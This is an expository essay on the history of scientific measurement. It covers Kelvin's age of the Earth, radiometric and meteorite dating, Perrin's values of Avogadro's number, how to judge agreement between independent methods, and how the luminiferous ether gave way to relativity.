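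England, Molnar and Richter tested this by adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model. Radioactive elements in the Earth release about 20 trillion watts, roughly half of what the planet now loses. But most of that heat is produced too deep to reach the surface by conduction in the time available. If the heat is spread evenly through the mantle, the layer of rock between crust and core, it amounts to A = 0.02 millionths of a watt per cubic metre. After time t, this adds 2A√(κt/π) to the heat flow at the surface, an increase of only 1.3 milliwatts per square metre after 100 million years. The table gives the heat flow calculated for each model with modern values, in milliwatts per square metre.

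| Time since the Earth solidified | Kelvin's rigid Earth | Rigid Earth with radioactive heat | Perry's Earth with a 50 km lid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million years | 80 | 81 | 77 |
| 100 million years | 39 | 40 | 76 |
| 1 billion years | 12 | 16 | 58 |
| 2 billion years | 9 | 14 | 43 |
| 4.5 billion years | 6 | 14 | 21 |

With radioactive heat included, the heat flow falls to 40 milliwatts after about 102 million years, only slightly later than the 96 million years without it. Kelvin's conclusion would have survived, and only a change in how heat moves inside the Earth could overturn it. Perry's simple model also gives too little heat flow at 4.5 billion years, but a convecting interior also brings up radioactive heat from great depth, which can make up the difference.

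The popular explanation is correct for the Sun, which shines because hydrogen in its core fuses into helium, a process nobody knew of in Kelvin's lifetime. In 1862 he wrote that sunlight could not last many million years more "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". His ages for the Earth and the Sun agreed, although they were wrong for different reasons.

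### A clock that did not depend on either side

In the 1890s, the disagreement showed that somebody had made a mistake, but not who. Physicists could doubt that erosion and evolution had always been as slow as geologists and biologists supposed, and geologists could doubt that the Earth was as simple as Kelvin assumed. Scientists needed a check that relied on neither heat flow nor erosion, and radioactivity provided one.

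A radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying in any given year. Uranium-238, the commonest form of uranium, turns through a series of steps into lead-206, and half of any quantity does so in 4.47 billion years. If a mineral contained no lead when it formed, and has neither gained nor lost uranium or lead since, its age follows from the ratio of the two:

lead-206/uranium-238 = e^(λt) − 1,

where λ, the decay constant, is 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. A mineral with one atom of lead-206 for every two of uranium-238 is therefore ln(1.5)/λ, or about 2.6 billion years old.

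The rate of radioactive decay does not depend on the Earth's thermal history. In 1915 Scientific American's *The Age of the Earth* explained why even the heat of the Sun would not change it. The temperature would have to be about 50 billion degrees for an average atom to carry as much energy as a decay releases. At far lower temperatures, almost no atom moves fast enough to interfere with decay.

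The early dates still had large errors. Some relied on helium, another product of the decay, which leaks out of minerals and makes them seem too young. Physicists also did not yet know about isotopes, so they could not distinguish lead produced by decay from lead present at the start. Nevertheless, within a few years of Rutherford's lecture, radiometric dating had raised the estimated age of the Earth to about 2 billion years. Not all geologists welcomed this, although they had long complained that Kelvin gave them too little time. According to Burchfield, they were very reluctant to give up their own methods and results, and accepted the longer timescale only after someone had shown that it was compatible with the rock record.

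Even an exact date for a rock gives only a minimum age for the Earth, because erosion and melting have destroyed the earliest crust. In 1956 the American geochemist Clair Patterson solved this problem with meteorites. He assumed that they had formed at the same time as the Earth and with the same initial mix of lead isotopes. Uranium has a second long-lived isotope, uranium-235, which decays to lead-207 about six times as fast as uranium-238 decays to lead-206. No radioactive decay produces lead-204, so its amount stays constant and geochemists can measure the other two lead isotopes against it.

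Suppose several meteorites began with identical lead but different amounts of uranium. Those with more uranium now have more lead-206 and lead-207. On a graph of lead-207/lead-204 against lead-206/lead-204, all of them lie on one straight line, whose slope is

(1/137.9) × (e^(λ₂₃₅t) − 1)/(e^(λ₂₃₈t) − 1).

The number 137.9 is the present ratio of uranium-238 to uranium-235, and the two λs are their decay constants. The slope depends only on age, so Patterson did not need to know how much uranium each meteorite had contained. The slope would be 0.22 after 3 billion years and 0.62 after 4.55 billion. His meteorites gave an age of 4.55 billion years, with an uncertainty of 70 million. Lead from Pacific floor sediment, which he used as a sample of the Earth's lead, fell on the same line. If the Earth had formed much later than the meteorites, or from different lead, its lead would probably not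 have fallen on that line. Later dating with other radioactive elements also gives about 4.5 billion years.

Radiometric dating showed that Kelvin's age for the Earth was wrong, but not which of his assumptions had misled him. The theory of heat he took from Fourier was sound. Geophysicists now use Kelvin's formula to describe how the ocean floor cools as it moves away from the ridges where it forms, and it works well for rock up to about 80 million years old. His main error was to assume that the Earth's interior cannot flow. Most scientists instead blamed his omission of radioactive heat, so they had no reason to question that assumption. As late as the 1960s, some geophysicists were trying to explain the Earth's heat flow with models of a rigid interior. England, Molnar and Richter think that if scientists had listened to Perry, they would have found it much harder to dismiss the idea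 that continents move.

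## Why does agreement between independent measurements count as evidence, and when does it mislead?

Clocks based on different radioactive elements give the same age for the Earth, about 4.5 billion years, which is partly why scientists trust the figure. In 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell called this kind of support a "consilience of inductions", which occurs when a hypothesis that explains one class of facts also explains a quite different class. One of his favourite examples was Newton's theory of gravity, which Newton worked out from the motions of the planets and the Moon, and which also explained the slow wobble of the Earth's axis.

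Whewell knew of no theory with such support that had later turned out to be false. His best examples were Newton's theory, which physicists have since replaced, and the wave theory of light, which has lost the ether, the medium in which his contemporaries thought light waves travelled. When Kelvin and the geologists disagreed, at least one side had to be wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a shared error or a false theory that is nearly right can produce it.

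### Perrin counts molecules

In 1900, thermodynamics, the general theory of heat and work, could correctly relate the pressure, temperature and energy of bodies without assuming that matter is made of atoms. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Ernst Mach regarded atoms as at best a tool for calculation.

The rival kinetic theory explained heat as the motion of molecules, but one of its predictions disagreed with experiment. If the molecules of a gas can store energy in n independent ways, the theory requires the ratio of the gas's specific heat at constant pressure to its specific heat at constant volume to be (n + 2)/n. Smooth hard spheres can only move in three directions, so the predicted ratio is 5/3, or 1.67. Experimenters had measured 1.4. According to Bas van Fraassen's *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008), James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders,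 said in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

The theory also contained a number that nobody could determine well, the number N of molecules in a mole of any substance, now called Avogadro's number. Chemists could compare the masses of two kinds of molecule by weighing equal volumes of gas, but without N they could not calculate the mass of a single molecule or the charge e of one hydrogen ion. Electrolysis gave the total charge F of a mole of these ions, and since F = Ne, finding N would also give e.

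The French physicist Jean Perrin used Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of microscopic grains in a liquid, to measure Avogadro's number, N. If the liquid's molecules cause this motion by striking the grains, a grain might behave like a very large molecule, with the same average energy of motion as the molecules around it. Perrin admitted that he was not certain of this, but he could test its consequences.

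One consequence is that grains in water should thin out with height as the atmosphere does:

n = n₀ × e^(−Nm′gh/RT)

Here n₀ and n are the numbers of grains at the lowest level and at a height h above it, m′ is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Perrin prepared grains of nearly equal size from gamboge, a yellow resin, and counted them under a microscope at four levels.

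| Height above the bottom (µm) | Grains counted (relative) | Best exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 47 | 48 |
| 65 | 22.6 | 23 |
| 95 | 12 | 11.1 |

The grains had a radius of 0.212 µm and were about a fifth denser than water, so m′ was about 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Their number fell to 12% over 90 µm. Solving the equation for N gives

N = RT × ln(100/12)/(m′gh) ≈ 7 × 10²³.

The density of air halves over about 5.5 km of height, while the concentration of these grains halved over about 30 µm. The ratio of the two heights, nearly 200 million, equals the ratio of a grain's effective mass to the mass of an air molecule.

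In 1905 Einstein had worked out how far such a grain should wander. Its mean squared displacement in any one direction over a time t is

⟨x²⟩ = RTt/(3πηrN),

where η is the viscosity of the liquid and r the grain's radius. A grain therefore needs four times as long to get twice as far. With a radius of 0.5 µm in water at room temperature, it typically moves about 0.9 µm in a second and 7 µm in a minute. Experimenters who had tried to measure the speed of the grains had failed, because a grain changes direction far too often for anyone to follow its path. Einstein's formula requires only its positions at the start and the end. Perrin had begun his work independently of Einstein's theory, as van Fraassen notes, and when he tested the formula he got nearly the same N as before.

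A third method used radium and involved no grains. Physicists counted the flashes or electrical pulses from a tiny sample and calculated that a gram of radium, with its short-lived decay products, emits about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ alpha particles a year. Each alpha particle becomes a helium atom, and the same gram produces about 0.16 cm³ of helium a year. A mole of gas fills about 22,400 cm³ at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, so N is roughly 6 × 10²³.

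In his book *Atoms* (1913), Perrin listed more than a dozen values. The table gives seven of them, with the main assumptions or measurements behind each.

| Phenomenon | N (× 10²³) | What the value relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Height distribution of grains | 6.83 | size and density of grains; equal energy of grains and molecules |
| Displacement of grains | 6.88 | size of grains; viscosity of liquid; equal energy |
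| Rotation of grains | 6.5 | size of grains; viscosity of liquid; equal energy |
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 | kinetic theory of gases |
| Spectrum of a black body | 6.4 | Planck's radiation law |
| Helium from radium | 6.4 | count of alpha particles |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 | theory of chance variations in density |

The modern value of Avogadro's number is 6.022 × 10²³. The three Brownian values are 8 to 14% too high, while those from gases, radiation and radium are within about 6%. The values from the height distribution and the displacements are much closer to each other than to the modern value.

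Even so, the view that matter is continuous and atoms are only a calculating device was abandoned. Ostwald accepted atoms in 1909. Thermodynamics remained an excellent approximation for bodies with huge numbers of molecules, but not for a grain small enough for collisions with molecules to move it noticeably.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose one method has given a value for N, and two other methods match it within their errors. If molecules do not exist, there is no reason for the methods to match. Say each of the two would come close enough by luck one time in ten, so both would do so one time in a hundred. If molecules exist and the methods are sound, they should match almost every time. Agreement is then about 100 times as probable if molecules exist as if they do not. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the earlier odds by it gives the new odds.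 Someone who had put the odds at 4 to 1 against molecules should now put them at about 25 to 1 in favour.

Now add a 10% chance of a shared error that forces the methods to agree whether or not the theory is true. If it is false, the chance of agreement is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

and the likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.109, or about 9. The same person would end up at only 2.3 to 1 in favour. More methods hardly help if the same error could affect them all.

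| Chance of a shared error | Ratio with two further methods | Ratio with four further methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |

If there is a 10% chance that the measurements share an error that would make them agree even if the theory were false, no amount of agreement among them can raise the likelihood ratio in the theory's favor above 10. Adding one method that could not share the error is therefore better than adding a dozen that could.

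These probabilities are invented, and scientists can seldom put a number on the chance of a shared error. The ratio also depends on what would be true if the theory were false. Astronomers can find Jupiter's mass from the orbits of its moons or from its pull on other planets, and the two results agree. Newton's theory and general relativity both predict this agreement to within the errors of most measurements, so it doesn't favour Newton over Einstein. Whewell made this kind of mistake. Consilience can be strong evidence against chance without being evidence against a rival theory that predicts the same agreement.

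### What Perrin's agreement showed

In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon presented Perrin's case as an argument from a common cause. If two guests at a dinner fall ill on the same night, we suspect something they both ate. Events A and B have occurred together more often than they would by chance, so P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). A common cause C explains this if A and B are independent once C is given, so that P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C). Radium and grains of resin do not influence each other, so Salmon concluded that the agreement over N must have a common cause, namely that matter consists of atoms.

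The comparison with the dinner is imperfect. Both guests ate from the same dish, while the radium and the resin have no such shared history and are instead linked by what they are made of. The argument works better as a comparison of likelihoods. Agreement between the measurements is expected if both substances consist of atoms and surprising otherwise.

Van Fraassen denies that Perrin's achievement was to prove that atoms exist. He argues that counting grains measures Avogadro's number only if one already assumes the kinetic theory, so the measurements cannot independently support that theory. In his view, scientists required that every important quantity in the theory be measurable and that different methods of measuring it give the same value. The kinetic theory failed this requirement for most of the nineteenth century, and Perrin completed the work of meeting it.

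To guard against circularity when a test assumes the theory being tested, van Fraassen borrows a condition from the philosopher Clark Glymour. Some possible result of the same measurements must contradict the theory. For example, the gas law PV = RT can be tested without knowing R in advance. Readings of P = 2, V = 3 and T = 30 give R = 0.2, and so do readings of P = 3, V = 1 and T = 15. If the second temperature had been 11, no value of R would have fitted both sets. Perrin's results could have conflicted in the same way.

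An earlier clash of this kind arose in the 1820s, when the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and got atomic weights that conflicted with other evidence. By 1836 he wanted to erase the word "atom" from science. Van Fraassen shows that Dumas was complaining about inconsistent measurements, though philosophers have often quoted him as an example of prejudice against invisible things. Dumas's measurements were sound, and so was the idea of atoms. His mistake was to assume that molecules of different elements contain the same number of atoms, when mercury vapour consists of single atoms and sulphur vapour contains large clusters.

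Van Fraassen is right that agreement over N left much of Perrin's theory unsupported. Perrin treated molecules as perfectly hard, elastic spheres, and physicists already had reasons to think this was wrong. Agreement supports only the parts of a theory that the different calculations need. But van Fraassen also quotes a passage from the end of Perrin's 1909 account that seems to help Salmon. Perrin explained there that equating two formulas for N eliminates it and leaves a direct relation between, for example, the decay of radium and Brownian motion. Anyone can test that relation without believing in molecules, and a theory of continuous matter gives no reason to expect it.

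In *Brownian Motion and Molecular Reality* (2020), George Smith and Raghav Seth call Perrin's work theory-mediated measurement, which means measuring something accessible and using a theory to calculate a quantity that is out of reach. They regard it as exemplary, although later critics doubted that it had measured anything about molecules. Perrin's most direct measurement was of the grains' energy, and to draw conclusions about molecules he had to assume that grains and molecules have equal energies. In their chapter *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory* (2020), Smith and Seth examine what his results imply without that assumption. In *Realism, physical meaningfulness, and molecular spectroscopy* (2023), Miyake and Smith think that philosophers have looked at the wrong period, because stable measurement of molecular quantities became possible only after the late 1920s. Perrin's own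 table, with values from 6.0 to 7.5, fits that judgement.

### When results cluster around a wrong value

Scientists often understate the errors in their measurements. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old values of the constants with later, more accurate ones. They counted how often the later value fell outside the range that the earlier scientists had considered 98% certain, which should happen 2% of the time. According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, it happened for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

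Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, pairing results for the same quantity. If the stated errors were right and followed a bell curve, hardly any pairs would differ by more than five standard deviations. But 2.4% of pairs did in particle physics, 2.0% in medicine and 7.8% among physical constants.

Overconfidence of this kind makes results disagree. Agreement is more likely to mislead when scientists know what answer to expect. Bailey also studied comparisons in which laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected value or one another's results. In these comparisons, 12% of pairs of results differed by more than five standard deviations, a far larger share than in particle physics. Expectations may have made the particle physicists' results agree more closely, but the laboratory comparisons also involved different kinds of measurement,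 from standard masses to contaminated food, so the difference is weak evidence on its own.

There are well-documented cases of measurements clustering around a wrong value. Henrion and Fischhoff's chapter *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012) cites a number that describes how strongly certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements have differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found an experimental cause for the difference.

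The speed of light is a clearer example of measurements that agreed but were wrong. In 1935 Francis Pease and Fred Pearson, completing an experiment that Michelson had begun with a rotating mirror, reported 299,774 km/s, with an estimated error of 6 km/s. Other physicists who used electrically controlled light beams got 299,771 and 299,776. In the early 1940s Raymond Birge recommended 299,776, with an estimated error of 4. The correct figure is 299,792, which is higher than Birge's by four times his estimated error. It emerged after the Second World War, partly because engineers found that distances measured by radar did not match ground surveys unless they used a higher value for the speed of light.

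In 1957 Birge looked back at eight of the earlier results, which came from four methods. They had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He suggested that an experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for faults until a result comes close to it, and then stops. Results that agree much better than their errors imply should therefore be treated with suspicion.

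The physicist Richard Feynman made a similar idea famous using the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured it by watching charged oil drops fall through air and rise in an electric field. His 1913 value was 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, while today's is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹. According to Feynman, later physicists got slightly higher numbers each time because they looked for mistakes when a result was far above Millikan's and looked less hard when it was close.

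SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values and shows little sign of such a slow climb. An X-ray measurement in 1928 gave 1.5924 ± 0.0023, which is suspiciously close to Millikan's value and about four times its stated error below the modern one. Later X-ray measurements gave 1.5988 in 1929 and 1.6031, slightly too high, in 1931. From 1935 the X-ray results stayed close to 1.602 or 1.603. According to SciPython, only two results from methods other than oil drops look tied to Millikan's, and the error range of one of them includes the modern value. Feynman's explanation may fit the 1928 result, but the record as a whole looks more like a jump when a better method arrived.

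### What makes two methods independent

Millikan's value for the electron's charge was too low mainly because the viscosity he used for air was too low. He calculated each drop's radius from its falling speed, which makes the radius proportional to the square root of the viscosity. The charge is proportional to the viscosity times the radius, and so to the viscosity to the power 3/2. A viscosity 0.4% too low therefore makes the charge 0.6% too low. Other laboratories could have repeated the experiment with new apparatus and more drops and got the same wrong answer if they used the same viscosity.

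Millikan's error also affected measurements of X-ray wavelengths, which seemed to be an unrelated subject. Physicists measured the wavelengths by reflecting X-rays from a crystal, and to do this they needed to know the spacing of its atoms. They calculated the spacing from the crystal's density and Avogadro's number, N. They calculated N in turn by dividing the Faraday constant, F, by Millikan's value of e. The spacing is proportional to the cube root of e, so the wavelengths came out about 0.2% too short. In the late 1920s, experimenters measured the same wavelengths with gratings whose lines were ruled a known distance apart. The results disagreed with the crystal wavelengths, which revealed the error in e.

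To judge whether two methods are independent, a scientist can ask whether finding an error in one would make the same error in the other more likely. The scientist can list everything each result depends on, including theories, constants, samples, instruments and the people who did the work, and look for items on both lists. A shared item is harmless if somebody has checked it separately. For example, all of Perrin's Brownian values used the gas constant, which other experiments had measured well. Hacking's electron and light microscopes could have features in common, as long as they did not share a way of producing false dots.

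Such lists are never complete. For five years, physicists at the LEP collider near Geneva measured the mass of the Z boson, a heavy particle, without knowing that local trains affected the result. Current leaking from the railway flowed through the metal beam pipe and changed the collider's magnetic field. Bailey points out that no two measurements can differ in all their apparatus, methods, theory and researchers, so they may always share some error.

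Experimenters can at least prevent their own expectations from making measurements agree. Fermilab's muon team had an outsider shift the rate of the experiment's clock by a secret amount and learned the amount only after finishing the analysis. Until then, nobody on the team could tell whether a correction moved the result towards or away from the theoretical prediction.

When two methods rely on the same doubtful quantity, it helps if they depend on it to different degrees. Perrin's N was inversely proportional to the cube of the grain radius when he calculated it from the height distribution, but only to the radius itself when he calculated it from displacements. If he had measured every radius 4% too small, N would have come out about 12% too large from the height distribution and about 4% too large from the displacements. His two values differed by less than 1%, so a common error in the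 radius cannot by itself explain why both were about 14% too high.

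## How did the luminiferous ether lose its place without a decisive experiment?

The wave theory of light, another of Whewell's examples, required a luminiferous (light-carrying) ether that supposedly filled all space. For most of the nineteenth century, physicists used the ether to correctly work out how light behaves in moving telescopes, prisms and streams of water. By 1920 most physicists had stopped believing in it, although no measurement had shown that it does not exist. One version of the ether theory makes the same predictions as special relativity, which replaced it.

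### What the ether explained

Light vibrates at right angles to its path, and a fluid cannot carry such waves, so the ether had to behave like an elastic solid. Yet the planets moved through it without slowing down.

Aberration, the yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions that Bradley had explained, suggested that the ether stays still. If the Earth dragged the nearby ether along, starlight would share the Earth's motion once it entered the dragged layer, and astronomers would not have to tilt their telescopes to catch it. *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Janssen and Stachel, 2004) quotes Thomas Young, who supposed in 1804 that the ether passes through matter "as freely perhaps as the wind passes through a grove of trees".

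In that case an ether wind should blow through every laboratory at the Earth's orbital speed, 30 km/s. But François Arago had tested in 1810 whether the Earth's motion changes the way a prism bends starlight, and found no change. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel explained this by proposing that a moving transparent body gives the light inside it a fraction f of its own speed. Suppose an astronomer fills a telescope tube with a medium of refractive index n (the factor by which it slows light) and aims it at a star overhead. If v is the Earth's speed and c the speed of light, the astronomer has to tilt the tube by an angle of

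n²(1 − f) × v/c.

An empty tube needs a tilt of v/c. If the Earth's motion has no effect on refraction, the two angles must be equal, which requires

f = 1 − 1/n².

For water, with n = 4/3, this fraction is 0.44. Fresnel therefore predicted that a telescope full of water would show the usual aberration, and the astronomer George Airy confirmed this in 1871.

Hippolyte Fizeau had already tested the coefficient more directly in 1851. He sent two beams of light through parallel tubes in which water flowed in opposite directions, so that one beam always travelled with the current and the other against it. The beams then met and formed fringes, bright and dark bands that move if one beam falls behind the other. The fringes would not have moved if water gave light none of its speed, and they would have moved further than Fizeau saw if it gave light all of it. The observed shift was close to the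 one Fresnel's fraction predicted. *Reconsidering Experiments* (Patton, 2011) recounts that Fizeau accepted the fraction reluctantly, because he found the idea of a partly dragged ether extraordinary and wanted more proof. In 1886 Michelson and Morley repeated the experiment and measured 0.434, with a possible error of 0.02, where the formula gives 0.437.

Physicists call an effect first-order if it is proportional to v/c, which is about 1/10,000 for the Earth in its orbit. Several physicists looked for a first-order effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, including James Clerk Maxwell, who found none in an 1864 experiment with prisms. Fresnel's coefficient explained all these null results, because it cancels the first-order effects of the ether wind in refraction, reflection and interference.

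Fresnel's own explanation of the coefficient was wrong, however. He supposed that the ether is n² times as dense inside a transparent body as outside, and that the body drags only the excess, which is 1 − 1/n² of the total and so matches the coefficient. But n depends on colour, and in the early 1870s Wilhelm Veltmann showed that each colour needs its own coefficient. A piece of glass would have to drag one amount of ether for red light and another for blue. Janssen and Stachel describe how physicists increasingly trusted the formula while doubting that matter dragged the ether.

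In the 1840s George Gabriel Stokes had proposed the main rival theory, in which the Earth completely drags along the ether near its surface, leaving no ether wind for laboratories to detect. His ether was rigid to the rapid vibrations of light but flowed around slow planets, much like Kelvin's cobbler's wax. But Stokes had to assume a special pattern of flow to explain aberration, and after 1851 he also needed Fresnel's coefficient to explain Fizeau's result.

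### The experiment of 1887

Shortly before his death in 1879, Maxwell argued that a laboratory test would have to time light going out to a mirror and back. The ether wind would slow the light in one direction and speed it up in the other, leaving an effect of only v²/c², one part in a hundred million. He thought this was too small to measure, but Michelson, then a young US Navy officer, tried to measure it.

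In his instrument, a half-silvered mirror splits a beam of light. The two halves travel along arms at right angles, reflect from mirrors at the ends and meet again to form fringes. Suppose both arms have length D and one of them points along the Earth's motion. A round trip on that arm takes

D/(c − v) + D/(c + v) ≈ (2D/c)(1 + v²/c²).

On the other arm the light has to head slightly upwind, like a swimmer crossing a river, and its speed relative to the instrument is √(c² − v²). The round trip takes

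2D/√(c² − v²) ≈ (2D/c)(1 + v²/2c²).

The first trip is longer by (D/c)(v²/c²), and in that time light travels a distance of Dv²/c². Turning the instrument through 90° swaps the arms, so the difference changes by twice that distance. The fringes move by one full spacing for each wavelength λ of change, so the expected shift is

2Dv²/(λc²).

Michelson's first attempt, in 1881, proved little. His arms were 1.2 m long, and for yellow light, with a wavelength of about 0.59 µm, the formula gives a shift of 0.04 of a fringe. He had expected about twice as much because he forgot that the wind also delays the light on the crosswise arm, a mistake the French physicist Alfred Potier pointed out later that year. He had to move the instrument from Berlin to Potsdam to escape traffic vibrations, and even there, stray disturbances shifted the fringes by up to 0.02 of a fringe, half the effect he was looking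 for. He still announced that the hypothesis of a stationary ether was wrong. Five years later, after repeating Fizeau's experiment, he and Morley concluded the opposite, that moving matter does not affect the ether at all.

For their 1887 experiment, Michelson and Morley reflected the light back and forth several times, which lengthened each arm to about 11 m. They mounted the mirrors on a block of stone 1.5 m square that floated on mercury, so that they could turn it without bending it. The expected shift was now

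2 × 11 × 10⁻⁸/(5.9 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 0.4 of a fringe.

Michelson and Morley kept the stone that carried their apparatus turning slowly, once every six minutes, and read the position of the interference fringes at sixteen points in each turn. *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* reports that the shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected amount (about 0.02 of a fringe) and probably less than a fortieth (about 0.01). The shift is proportional to the square of the speed, so the Earth's speed through the nearby ether was certainly less than a quarter of its orbital speed and probably less than a sixth.

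All these readings came from six sessions between 8 and 12 July. The Sun's motion through the ether might have cancelled the Earth's orbital motion that week. Six months later the two motions would have added up to 60 km/s and produced a shift of about 1.6 fringes. Michelson and Morley planned to repeat the experiment every three months to rule this out, but never did.

After Michelson and Morley's result, both leading ether theories had problems. Fresnel's stationary ether predicted a shift that did not appear. Stokes's dragged ether predicted no shift, but the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had shown in 1886 that Stokes's assumptions contradicted each other. The ether could not flow without rotating, as Stokes's account of aberration required, and also be at rest everywhere on the Earth's surface. Lorentz had suggested a compromise in which the Earth partly drags the ether. Michelson and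 Morley doubted that it could survive their result, although they had only limited the Earth's speed through the ether to a quarter or a sixth of its orbital speed, which left some room for it.

Partial dragging met a more serious difficulty after Hertz demonstrated that light is an electromagnetic wave. Physicists then needed an ether that would fit Maxwell's equations, and nobody could put a dragged ether into those equations and still explain aberration and Fizeau's moving-water experiment. Hertz worked out a theory in which matter carries all the ether inside it, though he knew it conflicted with Fizeau's result.

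### Lorentz repairs the theory

In 1889 the Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald suggested that objects moving through the ether become shorter in the direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). Lorentz independently proposed the same thing in 1892. If D in the formula for the arm along the Earth's motion becomes D√(1 − v²/c²), the round trip takes 2D/√(c² − v²), the same as on the other arm, and the expected shift disappears. At the Earth's orbital speed the contraction is five parts in a billion, which would shorten the Earth's diameter in that direction by about 6 cm. A ruler could not measure this, because the ruler would contract too.

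Lorentz had some reason to expect such an effect. He had found that electric charges in balance at rest in the ether stay in balance when moving through it if the whole arrangement contracts by this factor. But electric forces alone cannot hold a solid together, so he had to guess that the other forces between molecules behave in the same way.

By then Lorentz had adopted an ether that matter never drags. In his theory, matter contains charged particles that vibrate when light passes through and send out waves. These combine with the original light to produce a slower wave. If the body is moving, the particles' motion alters the combined wave by exactly the amount Fresnel's coefficient requires. The body therefore drags the light but not the ether, and different colours can have different coefficients.

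In 1895 Lorentz introduced a new variable that he called local time. For a system moving at speed v in the x direction,

t′ = t − vx/c².

Lorentz regarded local time, t′, as a mathematical aid. When he replaced t with t′ and adjusted the electric and magnetic fields correspondingly, the equations for a moving system took the same form as those for a system at rest, apart from terms of second order or higher in v/c. It followed that, to first order, every pattern of light and darkness possible in a laboratory at rest in the ether is also possible in a moving one. Most optical experiments end with someone observing such a pattern, so this single result, which Lorentz called the theorem of corresponding states, explained decades of failure to detect first-order effects of motion through the ether.

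Lorentz's theorem of corresponding states ignored terms of order v²/c², so it could not explain the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which was sensitive enough to detect effects of that size. Between 1899 and 1904 Lorentz worked out an exact version, but he had to assume that moving objects contract, that their electrons vibrate more slowly by the same factor, and that mass increases with speed according to a formula that Kaufmann thought he had refuted.

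Later critics accused Lorentz and FitzGerald of inventing the contraction merely to save the ether. *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies*, part of a dissertation by the historian of physics Michel Janssen, recounts that the philosopher Karl Popper thought the hypothesis had no testable consequences, and that Adolf Grünbaum corrected him in 1959. Grünbaum cited an experiment that Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike published in 1932, using an interferometer with arms of unequal length, D₁ and D₂. If objects contract and nothing else changes, the two round trips differ by

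2(D₁ − D₂)/√(c² − v²).

This time depends on v, so the fringes should drift as the Earth's speed through the ether changes over the day and the year. Kennedy and Thorndike found no drift. Their result contradicts FitzGerald's contraction on its own but agrees with Lorentz's full theory. In that theory, the moving light source also vibrates more slowly, by just enough to cancel the change.

A transparent body that has contracted in one direction might split light into two rays, as some crystals do. Lord Rayleigh in 1902 and DeWitt Brace in 1904 had looked for this splitting and did not find it. The full theory also explains why they found none, because the forces and masses inside the body change along with its length.

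### The same predictions without an ether

Poincaré realised by 1900 that Lorentz's local time is the time that clocks in a moving laboratory show if people there set them by exchanging light signals and assume that light travels equally fast in both directions. In 1905 Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion and that light has the same speed however its source moves. From these assumptions he derived the contraction, the slowing of clocks and the formula for moving electrons without any theory of how matter is built, and he called the ether "superfluous".

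Textbooks used to present Einstein's principles as a direct generalisation from the Michelson–Morley experiment. The historian Gerald Holton did much to discredit this story in 1969. Patton reports that Einstein told the physicist Robert Shankland that he could not remember whether he had known of Michelson's experiments when he wrote the 1905 paper, and that aberration and Fizeau's experiment had been "enough". This is weak evidence, because Einstein was speaking in the 1950s about events 45 years earlier.

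Fizeau's experiment supports relativity for a reason that he could not have imagined. He had considered three possibilities, that moving water drags all of the ether, some of it or none. In 1907 Max Laue derived the observed speed without any ether, from Einstein's rule for adding velocities:

(c/n + v)/(1 + v/nc) ≈ c/n + (1 − 1/n²)v.

The last term is Fresnel's. His formula had now outlived two explanations, his own partly dragged ether and Lorentz's vibrating charges in a stationary one. (Lorentz's charges still describe correctly how glass slows light.)

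Lorentz accepted the formulas of relativity but kept the ether. His theory matches all of Einstein's predictions only if we add Poincaré's corrections and require every law governing matter to keep its form under the Lorentz transformation, the equations that convert one observer's distances and times into another's. Maxwell's equations already have this property, called Lorentz invariance. Janssen and Stachel regard the completed theory as making the same predictions as special relativity.

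When two spaceships pass each other at constant speed, each crew measures the other's clocks as slow and the other's rulers as short. Under special relativity both crews are right, because they disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. In Lorentz's theory at most one crew is at rest in the ether. If one is, its measurements are correct, and the other crew gets its results because its own rulers have shrunk, its own clocks run slow and it has synchronized them incorrectly. But no experiment could show which crew, if either, is at rest, so the ether's state of rest is as undetectable as absolute rest in Newton's mechanics.

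### Experiments that came too late to decide

Dayton Miller, who had succeeded Michelson as Morley's partner, thought the basements where physicists had done these experiments might have trapped the ether. In the 1920s he took a larger interferometer up Mount Wilson in California and reported an ether wind of about 10 km/s. Einstein acknowledged that this result, if it held, would refute relativity. It would also have refuted Lorentz's completed theory. Other physicists then looked for the wind with more sensitive or better protected instruments. Michelson, Pease and Pearson found none, and in 1930 Georg Joos reported an upper limit of about 1.5 km/s on its speed.

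Nobody could explain Miller's readings at the time. Shankland and three colleagues reanalysed them in 1955, after Miller's death, and attributed them partly to chance variation and partly to temperature differences around the instrument. Most physicists had kept relativity in the meantime because independent experiments had failed to find the ether wind, so they did not need to know what had gone wrong on Mount Wilson.

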